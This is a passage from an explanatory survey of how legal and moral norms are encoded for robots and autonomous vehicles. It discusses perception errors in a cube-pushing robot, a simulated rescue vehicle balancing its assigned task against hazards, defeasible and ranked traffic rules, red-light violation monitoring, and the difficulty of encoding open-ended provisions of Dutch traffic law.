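Waldner and colleagues also measured how often the system responded to a breach that had not happened. The duty to leave the centre came into force 129 times for the social agent, but in 68 of these cases, more than half, the cube was not in the centre and there was no breach to repair. In those cases, the system reasoned correctly from the false premise that the cube was in the centre.

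The cube's predicted position was off by 3.1 centimetres on average, in cells 13.3 centimetres wide, and by at least 19 centimetres in the worst 1% of pushes. To separate the effect of such errors from other causes, the researchers also ran the social agent with the cube's true position. It then obeyed the law in 93% of runs, 28 percentage points more than with the predicted position, and they attribute the difference to perception.

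A safety margin is a simple remedy. When the social agent treated the cube as extending 4 centimetres further than it does, it obeyed the law in 88.7% of runs and reached its goal more often. However, this margin is too small to compensate for the largest errors, and a much wider one would presumably leave the cube no route around the centre.

### What counts as staying out of a cell?

Even if perception is perfect, an engineer has to decide what "the cube must not be in the centre" means. The ban could apply to the cube's midpoint or to the whole cube, and to its resting positions or to its whole path. Waldner and colleagues rescored the same runs under all four readings, checking only this ban. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each agent obeyed it.

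| Reading of the ban | Realistic | Social | Deviant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, at rest | 35.2 | 97.8 | 68.0 |
| Midpoint, whole path | 13.8 | 94.8 | 55.7 |
| Whole cube, at rest | 13.0 | 83.3 | 49.7 |
| Whole cube, whole path | 11.3 | 65.5 | 44.8 |

The social agent almost always obeys the law under the first reading but breaks it in a third of runs under the last, which is the strictest. The main results use the strictest reading, although the planner perceives the cube only at rest. In about 18% of runs, the social agent's cube entered the centre only while moving (bottom two rows). Around half of the breaches under the strictest reading would therefore count as compliant if the law concerned only where the cube stops.

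The right reading depends on the purpose of the ban. If the centre is a hot plate, any contact matters, but if it is a loading bay that must stay clear, passing over a corner does no harm. A legislator might write the rule without ever noticing the question. Waldner and colleagues suggest publishing each rule together with the test its drafters had in mind. Someone would still have to choose a reading, but people could check who chose it.

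### Leaving an assigned task

The arm's duties all come from its rules, but a robot may also have a duty to carry out its user's instructions, which can conflict with a moral duty. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) simulates a rescue vehicle whose user assigns it one of five victims. Each victim has a deadline, and the vehicle can carry two people to safety at a time. It ought not to enter hazard zones, such as areas on fire.

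The researchers compared five designs on 1,000 random maps. The table's last column shows how often each design rescued its assigned victim when hazard zones did not slow the vehicle.

| Agent | Stops to rescue others? | Avoids hazard zones? | Protects the assigned rescue? | Assigned victim rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | No other rescues to consider | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No | 63.3% |
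| Deontic | No | Yes | No other rescues to consider | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | No | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 81.1% |

Suppose the user assigns the vehicle to rescue John, and it passes near Sheila on the way. The utilitarian-deontic agent takes a safe route to Sheila, and John's deadline expires. The dutiful agent first checks whether it could still reach John in time if it rescued Sheila first. It could not, so it rescues John and then picks up Max, another victim nearby. On average, the dutiful agent rescued 1.54 people per map and the utilitarian-deontic agent 1.36, so the dutiful agent did not save fewer people overall by keeping its commitment.

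This is weaker evidence against utilitarianism than it may appear. When the utilitarian agent considers a detour, it evaluates only the situation just after it would pick up the extra victim, so it would not count John's death ten steps later. A utilitarian agent that looked further ahead would often make the same choice as the dutiful agent.

The experiments also show that an absolute norm can prevent rescues. The amoral agent always reached its assigned victim by driving through hazard zones, while the dutiful agent failed on almost one map in five. Some of these failures may occur because the dutiful agent avoids hazards by replacing one move at a time, without planning a new route. But the design cannot rank saving a life above avoiding a hazard, as Ross probably would have.

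In a second condition, each move into a hazard zone took six units of time instead of one. The amoral agent's success rate then fell to 72.6%, below the deontic agent's 81.3%. Obeying the norm now helped with the task because it kept the vehicle out of zones that slowed it down.

### Crossing a solid line

Traffic law has many norms with exceptions. For example, a driver must not cross a solid line, except to pass a stalled vehicle with care. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes a framework by Manas and Paschke that handles this example with layers. The base layer contains the ban, and a second layer lists the conditions that override it. If a car crosses the line, the system can check those conditions and, if they are met, record that the crossing was justified.

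In DDL, the exception would be a separate rule:

- solid line ⇒<sub>O</sub> do not cross
- solid line, stalled vehicle, taking care ⇒<sub>P</sub> cross
- The second rule is stronger than the first.

The Australian researcher Hanif Bhuiyan encoded Queensland's overtaking rules in DDL. According to *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (Collenette, Dennis and Fisher, 2022), Bhuiyan tested whether the system could identify when overtaking was safe in simulated scenarios, and experts interpreted the simulations.

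A third approach in Manas and colleagues' survey is a rulebook, which ranks the rules by importance. If a car cannot obey all of them, it breaks a less important rule to obey a more important one. In one proposal, avoiding harm to pedestrians ranks above traffic law, which ranks above customs such as taking turns where two lanes merge.

| Approach | What the designer writes | Status of the crossing |
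|---|---|---|
| Layered exceptions | a ban and the conditions that override it | a justified breach of the base rule |
| Defeasible rules | a ban and a stronger permission | no breach |
| Ranked rulebook | a ban and a more important rule that requires crossing | a breach of the less important rule |

The rulebook needs a rule that waiting behind the stalled vehicle would break, such as "do not hold up traffic". If this rule ranks above the ban on crossing the line, the car will pass the stalled vehicle. But it will also cross the line to overtake a slow tractor on an empty road, which the ban is meant to prevent. Layers and defeasible rules avoid this because their exceptions have conditions.

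Rulebooks are better at comparing bad options. Suppose the car has crossed the line illegally and can either return at once or stay on the wrong side for a kilometre. If the rulebook measures how long the car is over the line, it ranks returning at once higher, much as Hansson's ranking of worlds places the better of two imperfect outcomes above the worse. In DDL, a designer could write the chain "do not cross ⊗ return to your lane". But the permission to pass a stalled vehicle would defeat the whole chain, including the duty to return, so that duty needs its own rule. It seems sensible to use defeasible rules to work out which duties are in force, and a ranking to choose between plans when the car can't fulfil them all.

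When a car crosses a border, the rules and their priorities change. In *Cross-Border Legal Adaptation of Autonomous Vehicle Design*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2025) propose a tool for designers that attaches numbers to the conclusions of legal arguments. When two arguments conflict, the one whose conclusion has the higher number prevails. A conclusion can have several numbers, so a designer can compare the same arguments under different rankings and see which number determined the result.

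### Ambulances at red lights

After a crossing, someone may have to decide whether to impose a penalty. In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) split this work between two programs in a simulation of British road junctions. They wrote the rules in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can translate into Prolog.

1. A monitor, which stands for a traffic camera, sees only the light and the vehicle's movement. If a vehicle moves through a red light, the monitor records a potential violation.
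2. A validator, which has more information about the vehicle, checks whether the rules allowed it to enter the junction.
3. If they did, as for an ambulance, the validator classifies the violation as mitigated. If not, the violation is punishable.

This division keeps the camera simple, but "mitigated violation" is a misleading name. In the simulation, an ambulance is permitted to pass a red light if it can do so without causing an accident, so doing that is not a violation. Sartor and colleagues also mention drivers who escape a penalty for speeding because they were dealing with a medical emergency. Those drivers broke a rule but had an excuse. If a log gives both cases the same label, its readers cannot tell an exception from an unpunished violation.

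The simulation also assumes that every vehicle's sensors are correct. Waldner and colleagues' results suggest that this assumption would often be false for a robot that relies on a camera.

### Why traffic law resists simple encoding

Prakken, in a study cited by Collenette and colleagues, examined the challenges that Dutch traffic law poses for automated driving. Much of that law looks easy to encode. Drivers must keep to the right as much as possible, but need not in a motorway traffic jam. They must follow a police officer's instructions, which take priority over signs and rules. Traffic lights take priority over signs, and temporary signs over permanent ones.

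A designer can write these rules separately and rank them, or turn the ranking into explicit exceptions, as in "keep right, unless you are in a motorway traffic jam or an officer directs you otherwise". The ranked version follows the text of the law, so it is easier to update. Explicit exceptions make it easier to link a particular behaviour of the car to a particular rule. Software can convert the ranked version into one with explicit exceptions, so designers can have both advantages.

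The main difficulty comes from open-ended provisions, which nobody can reduce to a finite list of cases. The Dutch Road Traffic Act forbids anyone to cause danger on the road or to impede traffic. This general ban overrides the specific rules, so each of them has an exception for cases where obeying it would be dangerous. Dutch law also allows people to break a rule when this is necessary to protect a legitimate interest, for example by driving safely through a red light to get an injured person to hospital. A designer can easily give such a principle the highest priority in layers, in DDL or in a rulebook. But the car must still recognise when a situation is dangerous or when breaking a rule is necessary, and a priority relation does not help it do so.

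A car cannot always choose the most cautious option either. Police in California stopped one of Google's self-driving cars for travelling at 24 miles per hour in a 35-mile-per-hour zone, with a queue of traffic behind it. Google had capped the car's speed for safety, but state law forbids driving slowly enough to impede normal traffic unless the low speed is necessary for safety.

Dutch courts rarely deal with dilemmas in which a driver must choose whom to hit. They more often ask whether the driver took enough care to avoid the danger. When a car hits a cyclist or pedestrian, the owner is usually liable even if the other person made a mistake, because drivers have to anticipate such mistakes. For these cases, a self-driving car's ability to slow down near a school matters more than its ability to rank possible collisions.

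Some vague terms do have workable approximations. Manas and colleagues report that one team worked with legal experts to formalise the German duty to keep a "sufficient" distance. The team drew on court decisions and a rule of thumb that the distance in metres should be at least half the speed in kilometres per hour, which gives 50 metres at 100 km/h. Other researchers allow speeds up to 5% above the limit, to match how police enforce it. Engineers can test a car against such numbers, but in choosing them they decide questions that the law left open. Fifty metres may be sufficient on a dry road but far too little on ice, so a car programmed to follow only the number will sometimes drive too close while recording that it has complied.
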